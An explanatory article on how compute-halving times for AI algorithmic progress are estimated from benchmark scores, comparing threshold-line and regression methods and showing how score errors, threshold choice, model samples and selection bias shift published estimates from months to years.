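# How reliable are compute-halving estimates based on a single AI benchmark?

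## How a compute-halving time is calculated, and how score errors enter it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. More training compute usually yields a better model, but developers also improve model design, training procedures and data, so they can reach the same performance with fewer operations. The halving time is how long it takes for the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance to fall by half. Published values for AI range from about two to 16 months.

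To hold performance fixed, researchers usually choose a benchmark, which is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has long been used to test programs that recognise images, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, is one of several benchmarks for language models. The researchers then pick a threshold, a score that a model must reach to count, such as 50% of answers right. For language models, the measure can also be prediction loss, the average error a model makes in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) of text it has not seen, with lower loss being better. Either way, a halving time applies to one measure and one level on it, and errors in the scores carry over into the halving time.

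Forecasters use compute-halving estimates in models of future AI. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, assumes a baseline saving of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which is a halving time of nine months. Rules that set limits in FLOP also depend on these estimates. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, presumes "high impact capabilities" above 10^25 FLOP and requires the Commission to amend that number when algorithmic improvements make it necessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verifying an international agreement.

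### From two models to a halving time

Suppose that one model reached the threshold with C_old operations and that a later model reached the same threshold with C_new. Every halving divides the requirement by two, so the number of halvings between the two models is ln(C_old / C_new) / ln 2, where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing the elapsed time by the number of halvings gives the formula:

halving time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(C_old / C_new)

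If the compute requirement fell from 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in 14 months, a factor of 4, it halved twice, so the halving time is 7 months.

Many researchers report a yearly factor instead. A rate of "3× a year" means a model released today needs a third of the compute that an equally good model needed a year ago. With an elapsed time of 12 months, the formula converts 3× a year to a halving time of 7.6 months, 10× to 3.6 months and 60× to 2.0 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, likewise converts a guess of 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to a halving time of 6 months.

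When halving times are short, a small difference between them can hide a large disagreement about compute. If a level of performance takes 10^25 FLOP today and the requirement falls 10× a year (a halving time of 3.6 months), it will take 10^23 FLOP in two years. At 60× a year (2.0 months), it will take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 36 times less. At 3× a year (7.6 months), it will still take about 10^24 FLOP.

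The formula needs a compute figure for each model, and these figures are often estimates. If a developer has published a language model's size, the usual approximation is 6 × parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) × training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If the size is secret, outsiders can multiply the number of processors by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed that the developer probably achieved, which is commonly assumed to be 30%. An error in either model's estimate changes the compute ratio by the same factor. For example, if the estimate for the later model is half the true figure, the calculation includes one halving too many.

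The formula can be applied to models released close together, which can produce implausible rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. For that pair, the formula gives a halving time of 13 days, or an improvement of more than 240 million-fold a year. That rate is not credible because the formula treats a one-off difference in how efficiently the two companies trained their models as a month of progress in methods.

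### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

A saving in compute can also be expressed as an increase in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If methods have become nine times as efficient since 2023, training with 10^24 FLOP today amounts to 9 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute in 2023 terms, and should produce a model as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023.

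An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter explains the idea with a graph that has performance on the vertical axis and the logarithm of training compute on the horizontal. Models built with the same methods form a rising line, and better methods move that line to the left. A developer can then use less compute to reach the same performance, or use the same compute to reach higher performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the first the access effect, because more actors can afford a given level of performance, and the second the performance effect, because those who spend most can go beyond that level. The paper measures the horizontal axis in dollars, so cheaper chips also move the line to the left.

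Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a performance level that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the increase in the best performance attainable with a given amount of compute as methods improve. If the lines on a graph of performance against compute were straight and parallel, a single sideways shift would describe both kinds of progress, and either could be calculated from the other, but often this isn't possible.

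*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives two reasons why catch-up may run ahead of the frontier. The first is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The Epoch AI essay cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. That is a saving of more than thirty times if, as is usual, the compute used to train the large model is left out. But distillation needs a better model to copy. A developer whose best model took 10^25 FLOP can use it to train nearly equal models with less compute, but this doesn't show the developer how to get a better model from the next 10^25 FLOP. The second reason is imitation. Once one company has shown that something is possible, others know that it is worth trying and often have some idea of how to do it. Scher also notes an opposing effect. Where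 extra compute brings little further improvement, the frontier can hardly advance without better methods, so each new method is equivalent to a large increase in compute.

Catch-up progress is also much easier to measure, because it requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates. To measure frontier progress, researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models how well an earlier year's methods would have done with far more compute than anyone used on them at the time. Most halving times therefore describe catch-up progress, or describe frontier progress only on the assumption that the lines are parallel. Applying a catch-up figure from a period of heavy distillation to the frontier may give a badly wrong estimate, even if every score behind the figure is correct.

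### The threshold line

In practice researchers have more than two models, and they combine them in one of two ways. The more direct is to draw a line through the cheapest models that reach a threshold:

1. Fix the threshold and list every model that reaches it, with its release date and training compute.
2. Go through the list in order of release. Keep the first model, and after that keep only those that used less compute than every model before them.
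3. Plot the logarithm (base 10) of the compute of the remaining models against their release dates, and fit a straight line.
4. Read off how many orders of magnitude the line falls per year. The halving time in months is 3.6 divided by that number.

Suppose the record for the least compute used to score 50% was 10^24 FLOP in January 2023, 4 × 10^23 in January 2024 and 10^23 in January 2025. A line fitted to these records falls by half an order of magnitude a year, which gives a halving time of 7.2 months. A model from mid-2024 that reached 50% with 8 × 10^23 FLOP is left out of the fit because an earlier model had done so with less compute.

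Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied this method in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained a series of image classifiers themselves and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, a well-known model from 2012. Scher applied it to language models that developers had already released, fitting a separate line at each of a series of thresholds on an average of ten benchmarks and then summarising the slopes.

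The threshold line requires almost no theory, but the result depends on a handful of models. The first model to reach the threshold is included however inefficient its training was, and if it was very inefficient, successors with ordinary efficiency make progress look rapid. After that, only models that reach the threshold with record-low compute count. A model can set a record because it is efficient, but also because someone underestimated its compute or because its score is too high, so the procedure selects for errors in those directions. Errors in the opposite direction mostly drop out at step 2. Random noise, which would average out in most statistics, can therefore change the line's slope.

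### The regression

The alternative is to fit a regression to all models, including those that broke no record. The regression finds the formula that best predicts a model's score from its compute and date.

Raw scores are awkward for this purpose, since they cannot go above 100%. Plotted against the logarithm of compute they tend to trace an S, flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat at the top. The usual remedy is to convert them to log-odds, the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1 and 88% has log-odds of 2. On this scale the S becomes roughly a straight line, and the regression can take a simple form:

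log-odds = a + s × log10(training compute) + g × (years since the start) + error

The coefficient s is the gain from ten times as much compute at a given date. The coefficient g is the gain from one year of better methods at a given amount of compute. To find the halving time, hold the log-odds constant and let a year pass. Better methods add g, so compute can fall until it has taken g away again, which happens after a fall of g/s orders of magnitude. It follows that

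halving time in months = 12 × log10(2) × s / g

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, put s at 0.79 for MMLU-Pro. With that slope, progress of 3× a year corresponds to a g of 0.38, and the formula gives a compute-halving time of 7.6 months.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses a more elaborate version of this regression on ImageNet scores, with a separate term for the amount of training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses prediction loss instead of the score and lets the efficiency of parameters and of data improve at different rates. Since compute is proportional to parameters times data, the two rates add together. If the parameters needed for a given loss halved every 24 months and the data every 12, compute would halve every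 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

A regression on two hundred models is less sensitive to a single unusual model, but it relies on assumptions about the shape of the relationship that can distort the estimate. The simple form above assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. The Epoch AI essay, whose author had made that assumption in an earlier paper, reports a criticism by the researcher Parker Whitfill that it might make the estimated rate of growth as much as nine times too fast. Compute and date also rise together. When nearly all the newer models are also larger, the data contain little information about how much of an improvement to attribute to s and how much to g. Because the halving time is a ratio of the two, overestimating one and underestimating the other push it in the same direction.

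### How far the published figures differ

| Halving time | Same rate per year | Source | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7× | Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, 2012 to 2019 (threshold line) |
| 9 months | 2.5× | Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy as a function of compute, data and date (regression) |
| 8 months | 2.8× | Ho and colleagues | Prediction loss of language models, 2012 to 2023 (regression) |
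| 2 to 3 months | 60× to 16× | Scher | Cheapest language models at several thresholds on a ten-benchmark average, 2023 to 2025 (threshold line) |

The 8- and 9-month estimates are close partly by luck. Erdil and Besiroglu give a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months, and the published version of the paper by Ho and colleagues gives a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. Both intervals include rates twice as fast and half as fast as the headline estimate. The four rows also don't measure the same quantity, because they differ in the kind of model, the period, the measure of performance and the method. Ho and colleagues deliberately left out everything that developers do to a model after its main training run, whereas Scher's scores include it.

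### What an undeserved point is worth

The intervals above allow for scatter in the data but not for scores that are systematically too high, for example because later models saw some of the test questions during training. The effect of such an error follows from the regression equation.

Let the later models have scores that are too high by d log-odds, and the earlier models have correct ones. At a given amount of compute, the later models then appear better by d than they are. How much extra compute would have produced the same rise honestly? Ten times as much compute adds s, so M times as much adds s × log10(M). Setting this equal to d and solving for M gives

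M = 10^(d/s)

An undeserved gain of d log-odds in the later models therefore looks like an M-fold saving in compute, on top of any real saving. The same expression applies to deserved gains, and Mertens and colleagues use it to estimate improvements in efficiency. After allowing for compute and developer, they found that models from the last part of their period scored 0.69 log-odds higher than models from the first part, which corresponds to a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency (10^(0.69/0.79)).

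The threshold line gives the same result. If scores are too high by d, a model whose true level is d below the threshold will pass. Training that model takes 10^(d/s) times less compute, using the methods available at the time, than training one that truly reaches the threshold. It becomes the new record for least compute, so the line ends too low by exactly that factor.

For example, suppose s = 0.79 and the later models score 55% on a test when an accurate score would be 50%. The error raises their log-odds by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Since 10^(0.20/0.79) is 1.8, a five-point error in the middle of the scale appears as a 1.8-fold saving in compute, or 0.84 of a halving.

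The effect of this five-point error on the halving time depends on how far apart in time the earlier and later models are. Suppose true progress is 3× a year, which is a halving time of 7.6 months. If the models are two years apart, the real saving is 9-fold and the apparent saving is about 16-fold, or 4.0× a year. This gives a halving time of 6.0 months, about a fifth too short. If they are only six months apart, the real saving is 1.7-fold and the apparent saving is 3.1-fold, or about 9.7× a year. This gives a halving time of 3.7 months, about half the true value.

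An error of five points matters because the real effect is also small when expressed in score. Two years of rapid progress might bring a 9-fold gain in efficiency, which is worth 0.79 × log10(9), or 0.75 log-odds. That would lift a model from 50% to 68% at constant compute, and a 5-point error is more than a quarter of that 18-point gain. Because it takes a large increase in compute to raise the score a little, converting scores back to compute magnifies differences in score, including errors.

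If the earlier scores are inflated too, the false factor depends only on the difference in inflation. It is 10^((d_late − d_early)/s), where d_early and d_late are the inflation in the earlier and later models' scores. Equal inflation cancels, so the halving time is still correct. Inflation in the earlier models alone hides real progress by making those models look better than they were. The table gives the apparent rate for each case, again with true progress of 3× a year and an inflation of 0.20 log-odds.

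| Inflated scores | Models six months apart | Models two years apart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0× a year (7.6 months) | 3.0× a year (7.6 months) |
| Later models only | 9.7× a year (3.7 months) | 4.0× a year (6.0 months) |
| Earlier and later models equally | 3.0× a year (7.6 months) | 3.0× a year (7.6 months) |
| Earlier models only | 0.93× a year (no halving) | 2.2× a year (10.3 months) |

In the bottom row, over six months, the error is larger than the real saving, and the compute requirement appears to rise.

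Inflated benchmark scores make the estimated halving time too short only if the inflation is greater in later models than in earlier ones. If the inflation increases just once, its effect on the estimate shrinks as the period gets longer. Spread over ten years, the five points would raise the estimated rate from 3.0× to 3.2× a year. Inflation that grows by 0.10 log-odds every year multiplies the yearly rate by 1.3 for as long as it continues, and collecting more years of data does not reduce that error.

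"Equal" here means equal in log-odds, not in percentage points. A rise from 50% to 55% is 0.20 log-odds, but a rise from 20% to 25% is 0.29, which looks like a 2.3-fold saving in compute. Multiple-choice scores also need correcting for guessing before the rule applies, as in the data of Mertens and colleagues. If blind guessing gets 10% right, a raw score of 55% corresponds to a corrected score of 50%.

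The slope s is the least certain input. Mertens and colleagues estimated it at 0.79, with a standard error of 0.19, from 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025, excluding "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In subsets of their data, the slope ranges from 0.47 for the larger models of major developers to 1.10 for the smaller ones. The five undeserved points would look like a 1.5-fold saving in compute at a slope of 1.10 and a 2.7-fold saving at 0.47, which over two years would turn 3× a year into 4.9×. A given score error therefore distorts the estimate more when scores respond weakly to extra compute. Other benchmarks have different slopes, so 0.79 gives only the order of magnitude of an error.

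## How the choice of benchmark, threshold and models changes the answer

Even if every score is accurate, the estimated halving time can change several-fold with the choice of benchmark, threshold and models, because compute requirements fall faster for some choices than for others. Several of the studies already introduced include enough detail to show the size of this effect.

### AlexNet's accuracy as the threshold

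Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's result on ImageNet as their threshold. It was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the share of test photographs for which the correct label was among the model's five best guesses. The later classifiers they trained were mostly public re-implementations. They calculated the compute each had used by the time it matched AlexNet by multiplying the operations per photograph by the number of photographs in an epoch (one pass through the training set) and by the number of epochs. Five later models set successive records for the least compute. The first, GoogLeNet, needed 4.3 times less than AlexNet, and EfficientNet-b0, which came out in 2019, needed 44 times less. A 44-fold reduction over about seven years gives a halving time of 16 months.

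The 44-fold figure depends partly on when AlexNet's training ended. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs but had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. The last 28 epochs took almost a third of the compute and added 0.3 percentage points. Hernandez and Brown calculate that, with the same later models, stopping AlexNet's training at 62 epochs would have reduced the gain to 30-fold, a halving time of about 18 months.

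Decisions about the later models could matter more. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes a model, and the standard schedule cuts it tenfold at fixed intervals. Under that schedule, many models matched AlexNet's accuracy at exactly 31 epochs, when the first cut took effect. Smoothing the schedule often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. Scaling down ResNet-50, a network with much higher final accuracy, also reduced the compute it needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 2.1. Developers normally aim for the best final accuracy rather than the least compute needed to reach a level that others passed years ago. The measured fall in compute at an old threshold therefore depends partly on whether anyone has built or adjusted a model to suit that threshold.

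Hernandez and Brown made the same kind of comparison for pairs of models on other tasks:

| Task | Earlier and later model | Fall in compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet's level | AlexNet, EfficientNet | 44× | 16 months |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50's level | ResNet, EfficientNet | 10× | 17 months |
| Translation | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61× | 6 months |
| Translation | GNMT, Transformer | 9× | 4 months |
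| The board game Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8× | 4 months |
| The video game Dota | OpenAI Five, its rerun | 5× | 25 days |

The shortest halving time in the table is about a twentieth of the longest. The Go and Dota figures mostly reflect one research group improving its own system over a year or less, and the paper treats them as a different regime from the others. The gap between ImageNet and translation is harder to discount. The compute needed for a fixed quality of translation fell 61-fold in three years, so a forecaster who relied on ImageNet alone would have estimated a halving time more than twice as long as the one for translation.

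Even this sample of tasks is favourable, because all of them had attracted heavy investment and researchers agreed that progress on them had been large. Hernandez and Brown leave open whether similar rates hold on other tasks, and they mention certain reasoning tasks on which the same techniques might bring only small gains.

A threshold line also cannot begin until some model has reached the threshold, so it leaves out the progress that made the threshold attainable. By the paper's rough guess, scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, until it matched AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. For this reason, 44× may strongly understate progress in image classification, according to the paper.

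### Easy and hard thresholds

Erdil and Besiroglu objected that a threshold as low as AlexNet's understates progress for another reason. Early methods can reach an easy level with moderately more compute, so they look nearly as good as later ones. At a hard level, early methods might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute, and better methods then seem to account for almost the whole gain. An appendix gives halving times at several levels of top-1 accuracy, for which only the model's first guess counts:

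| Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the paper, says the estimated halving time can vary by around a factor of ten. Most of that variation comes from thresholds above 84%. Between thresholds of 60% and 80%, the halving time shortens by only a month, which is consistent with the 16 and 17 months that Hernandez and Brown found at their two levels. The best models trained without extra photographs reached about 87% at the time, so the models that passed 88% must have been few and mostly recent. A line fitted to a few records from a short period can easily be very steep, and scores near a benchmark's ceiling distort the estimate further.

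The table also casts doubt on the paper's explanation of why its estimate is shorter than 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu first attribute the difference to the low threshold. But AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is about 63%, and their table gives less than half of the 16 months at both 60% and 70%, so the low threshold cannot explain the difference. The choice of models may explain it instead. Hernandez and Brown relied on re-implementations, and their line ends at EfficientNet, which was designed using automated architecture search. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded re-implementations because they found the reported performance unreliable and thought newer software might help old models. They also excluded models from architecture search, because these probably respond differently to extra compute.

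Their nine-month figure does not depend on a threshold. It comes from a regression on about a hundred models, which in simplified form is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(training compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(training images)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a shortage of either compute or data keeps accuracy low. A year of better methods adds α_year to C, so the halving time in months is 12 × ln 2 × α_compute / α_year. The fitted values, α_compute = 0.154 and α_year = 0.159, give 8.1 months. Erdil and Besiroglu then refitted the model to many random resamples of the data and reported the average halving time, 8.95 months.

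There were too few models to estimate every coefficient reliably. When the researchers fitted the regression without prior assumptions about the coefficients, about 5% of the resamples gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. The regression also applies one rate of improvement to training runs of every size, whereas *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that past gains have mostly favoured large runs. Epoch AI points out that the confidence interval, about 4 to 25 months, includes the earlier 16-month estimate. The nine-month estimate is therefore weak evidence that 16 months was too long.

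### Two exams and four samples of language models

Mertens and colleagues had far more models to work with. Their regression on 809 language models is

log-odds = β₀ + β_c × log10(training compute) + period + developer + residual

This regression replaces the steady yearly gain in the previous section's simple regression with separate terms for three periods between late 2022 and early 2025. It also adds a term for each of ten major developers, and one each for small, medium and large groups of others. The change in the period term is shared progress, the gain common to all developers. The residual contains whatever is particular to a single model.

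Between the first and last periods, shared progress amounted to a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency on MMLU-Pro and an 11-fold gain on MATH Level 5, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19.5 months apart, so the halving times are roughly 6.7 and 5.6 months. Changing the benchmark therefore had a modest effect here.

Changing the sample had a much larger one. Mertens and colleagues also report the MMLU-Pro regression for major developers only, and for the larger and smaller halves of those developers' models. Converting the coefficients in the same way gives the following figures:

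| Models in the regression | Number | Shared gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 7.5× | 6.7 months |
| Major developers | 122 | 2.2× | 17 months |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 51× | 3.4 months |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.7× | 25 months |

The second and fourth rows are statistically compatible with no shared progress. The 51-fold gain is partly due to that group's low slope (0.47), which magnifies differences in score. The samples are too small to show that methods for large models improved thirty times as much as methods for small ones. But a researcher who had collected only one of these samples would have had no sign of how different the others were.

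The estimate also depends on the period studied. The full regression shows a 7.8-fold gain from the first period to the second and a 7.5-fold gain from the first to the third. All the measured progress therefore falls between the first two periods, and a study that began in late 2023 would have found no halving. The uncertainty is large enough that methods may well have kept improving in 2024, but the average rate doesn't show how uneven the estimates are.

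Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest models that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correction for guessing. Among major developers, the first was Google's Flan-UL2, which scored 16.6% and was trained with 10^23.1 FLOP. The smallest was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which scored 18.0% and was trained with 10^21.4 FLOP, about 50 times less compute. When the researchers included small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. The first model had passed 15% by January 2023 and the data end in March 2025, so the fall took at most 26 months. The halving time was therefore at most 4.6 months for major developers and at most 2.0 months for all developers. The regression on the same benchmark gave 6.7 months.

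Part of the difference comes from switching developers. With its smaller compute budget, Minitron should have scored 1.4 log-odds below Flan-UL2. Shared progress added 0.7 to its score, and Nvidia's efficiency advantage over Google added 0.8. About half of the 50-fold saving therefore comes from a difference between the two companies, which the regression assigns to the developer terms but the threshold comparison counts as progress over time.

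The rest has to do with picking the model that used the least compute from a large group. After allowing for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were still 41 times as compute-efficient as models at the 10th (186 times on MATH Level 5). If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with that 41-fold spread, the best of 100 models will typically be about four times as efficient as the best of ten. The record for least compute will then fall as developers release more models, even if methods do not improve. Small developers supplied most of the 809 models, which helps explain how including them could turn a 50-fold fall into an 8,000-fold one.

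### From 2× to 30,000× a year

The fastest published estimate, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, comes from threshold lines of this kind. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database of models and scores from the Intelligence Index, a ten-benchmark average published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He kept only models whose compute estimates Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely", and made a few corrections of his own. He set thresholds every 5 points, from 5 to 65. Only one model set a record at 65, so that threshold has no line.

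| Threshold | Records | First and last record | Rate per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023, August 2025 | 16× | 3.0 months |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023, April 2024 | 70× | 2.0 months |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023, July 2025 | 11× | 3.5 months |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023, July 2025 | 8.6× | 3.9 months |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024, July 2025 | 210× | 1.6 months |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024, September 2025 | 17× | 3.0 months |
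| 35 | 5 | January 2025, September 2025 | 26× | 2.6 months |
| 40 | 6 | January 2025, September 2025 | 16× | 3.0 months |
| 45 | 6 | February 2025, September 2025 | 30,000× | 0.8 months |
| 50 | 2 | August 2025, September 2025 | 2.1× | 11 months |
| 55 | 2 | August 2025, September 2025 | 11× | 3.4 months |
| 60 | 2 | August 2025, September 2025 | 5.7× | 4.8 months |

Scher summarised these rates with a median and a weighted average. The median is 16× a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. The weighted average of the slopes is 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×, a halving time of 2.0 months. He chose the weights by judgement and set them to zero for thresholds of 50 and above. Much of the gap between the two summaries comes from the 45-point threshold. Without it, the same weights give about 25× a year. Weighting all twelve slopes equally gives about 30×.

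The line at 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold about a week later and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used much less compute. Scher acknowledges that methods did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. The whole line covers less than seven months, so converting it to a yearly rate exaggerates the difference further. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats the 30,000-fold rate as an obviously dubious outlier and puts more weight on the median. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a similar method to check its main results and also got a very wide range.

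The 70-fold rate at 10 points has a different weakness. It comes from a line through the records, which leaves out the 17 months between the last record, in April 2024, and the newest model in the data, from September 2025. No model in the data from those months reached the threshold with less compute. Spread over the whole period, the same fall in compute would be about 6× a year.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the same developer, Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and performed better with one-eleventh of the training compute, which implies a halving time of at most 2.2 months. However, the later model is a reasoning model and produced about seven times as much text when answering the benchmark questions, so some of the reduction in training compute depended on using more compute to answer questions.

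### The dispute over the estimate

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the estimate in comments on Scher's essay because he thought two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, accounted for most of the result. Many people believe that the developers of both made up for inefficient methods with very large amounts of compute. If so, later models will seem to need far less compute than these two, but the size of that reduction is weak evidence about catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Since a single average describes neither kind of catching up, Shah suggested reporting one figure for catching up with less efficient developers and another for catching up with those three companies.

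When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16× a year and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. He also pointed out that neither model appears on the lines at 30, 35 and 40 points, which still fall by 16× to 26× a year, and that the line at 45 remains extremely steep without Grok 3. Shah accepted that his claim about the two models was wrong. He still thought the drop in the weighted average was significant given how little data Scher had removed, and he preferred the median.

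Shah also objected to the spread of the results, which he took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The yearly rate at a single threshold can range from 1.2× to more than a million billion×, depending on which compute estimates the analysis includes. He added that the method cannot produce a rate below 1×. Each record by definition uses less compute than the one before, so a line fitted through the records always slopes down, and random errors in the compute estimates would be enough to produce apparent progress.

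The lines are also sensitive to individual models. When Scher removed one record-setting model at a time and recalculated, the rate at the 10-point threshold ranged from 1.2× to about ten million× a year, because only three models define that line. The range was usually much narrower at thresholds with more records. He concluded that outliers were not the main cause of the fast rates. In reply to Shah, he said that the spread is a reason to distrust any particular number, but that most of the range is still above the 3× a year he had previously believed. He estimates overall catch-up progress at 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

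Another criticism in the comments was that Artificial Analysis labels some scores, especially those of older models, as estimates without explaining how it produced them, so the first part of several lines is based on scores of unknown quality. Scher replied that the scores look reasonable and that models from July 2024 onwards, which the firm mostly tested itself, give similar results, with a median of about 17× and a weighted average of about 70×.

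These reruns show that the median doesn't depend on Grok 3, Llama 3.1 or the oldest scores. But the twelve measurements it summarizes are not independent, because the same models set records at several thresholds. GPT-4, for example, is the first model on the four lowest lines. It scores 21.5, and Scher thinks it may really have been the first model to pass 10 and 15 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in November 2022, passed 5 points earlier with a score of 8.3, but it is missing from the data because it has no compute estimate. The 5-point line therefore starts with a model that was much better than the threshold required and probably used more compute than was needed to reach it, which probably makes the line too steep.

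By the end of the exchange, Shah agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress and found 16× to 26× reasonable, or slightly high, as the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score. The two also made similar forecasts for September 2026. Shah still thought such figures overestimate catch-up progress itself, partly because developers are more likely to have tuned later models to benchmarks.

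### Models without a compute figure

Companies that keep their methods secret rarely reveal how much compute they used, and a model without a compute figure cannot be plotted on a threshold line. The effect on the slope depends on where the missing model would have been. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model to reach Grok 3's level, and Scher thinks it plausible that o1 used less compute than Grok 3. In that case, including o1 would have meant that Grok 3 set no record, and the line would have started lower and fallen more slowly. If the missing model is recent and used little compute, the line ends too high and the estimated rate is too low. Shah expects that omissions usually make the rate too low.

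Researchers can include more models by accepting rougher compute estimates, but rough estimates are a problem for a threshold line because it selects the lowest ones. An early version of Scher's analysis produced rates as high as 200× a year because the database contained wrong figures for a couple of models. Even the median, which barely changed when he removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, depends on how strict the filter is. It is 13× a year with only the "confident" estimates, 16× with the "likely" ones added and 70× with all of them. The last figure is so high largely because the full set includes Grok 4, which is the first model on the lines for the four highest thresholds. Those four lines, out of thirteen, fall by an impossible 100 million-fold or more a year, which is enough to raise the median.

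A regression on hundreds of models depends less on any single model. Mertens and colleagues took figures for 16 models, mainly large closed ones, from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that publishes estimates of model and data sizes. When they dropped these models, the best performer in the data changed from GPT-4.5, trained with an estimated 10^27.6 FLOP, to DeepSeek V3, trained with 10^25.8 FLOP, but the contribution of shared progress stayed at 0.7 log-odds.

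### When methods and training size go together

Regressions that assume all developers use equally good methods at a given date have another weakness, which more data does not fix. Developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing, for instance in small experiments, how well their methods work. The regressions can therefore measure progress incorrectly, depending on who trains the large models and who trains the small ones. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines this weakness in the regression on prediction loss by Ho and colleagues.

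Whitfill reduces the problem to a single input, the amount of training data, and adds a term ε for how far a developer's methods are ahead of or behind the average for that year:

ln(loss) = constant − β × ln(data) − β_year × (years since the start) − β × ε

The rate of progress is β_year / β, the yearly gain from better methods divided by the gain from more data. The published regression has no ε, so it does not account for some developers having better methods than others. If developers with better methods also use more data, the regression attributes some of the benefit of their methods to the data. The estimate of β is then too large and the rate of progress too low. If they use less data, their models do well despite smaller data sets, so data looks less useful than it is. The estimate of β is then too small and the rate too high. Whitfill proves that the errors go in these directions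 as long as data sets have grown over time and any tendency for developers with better methods to use less data is not extremely strong.

Developers of larger models could plausibly be either more or less efficient with their compute. The companies with the largest data sets also tend to have the strongest engineering teams, but a company whose methods are good enough to lead the market with a modest training run has little reason to pay for a massive one. Mertens and colleagues found weak evidence that developers of larger models tend to be less efficient, although the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

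To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran simulations with the actual dates and data sizes from Ho and colleagues. He set the true rate of progress in data efficiency at 45% a year, which halves the data requirement every 18 months, and varied the correlation between data size and ε. The regression estimated 16.5% a year (a halving time of 50 months) when the correlation was 0.5, and 93% a year (9 months) when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes of these errors seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much developers differ.

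He also compared Ho and colleagues' estimate of β, about 0.04, with experiments in which researchers trained models of different sizes using the same methods. Differences between developers cannot affect these experiments, which put β at about 0.37. Because the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, a value nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If that applied in full to Ho and colleagues' overall halving time of 8 months, the correct figure would be 72 months, or progress of about 1.1× a year.

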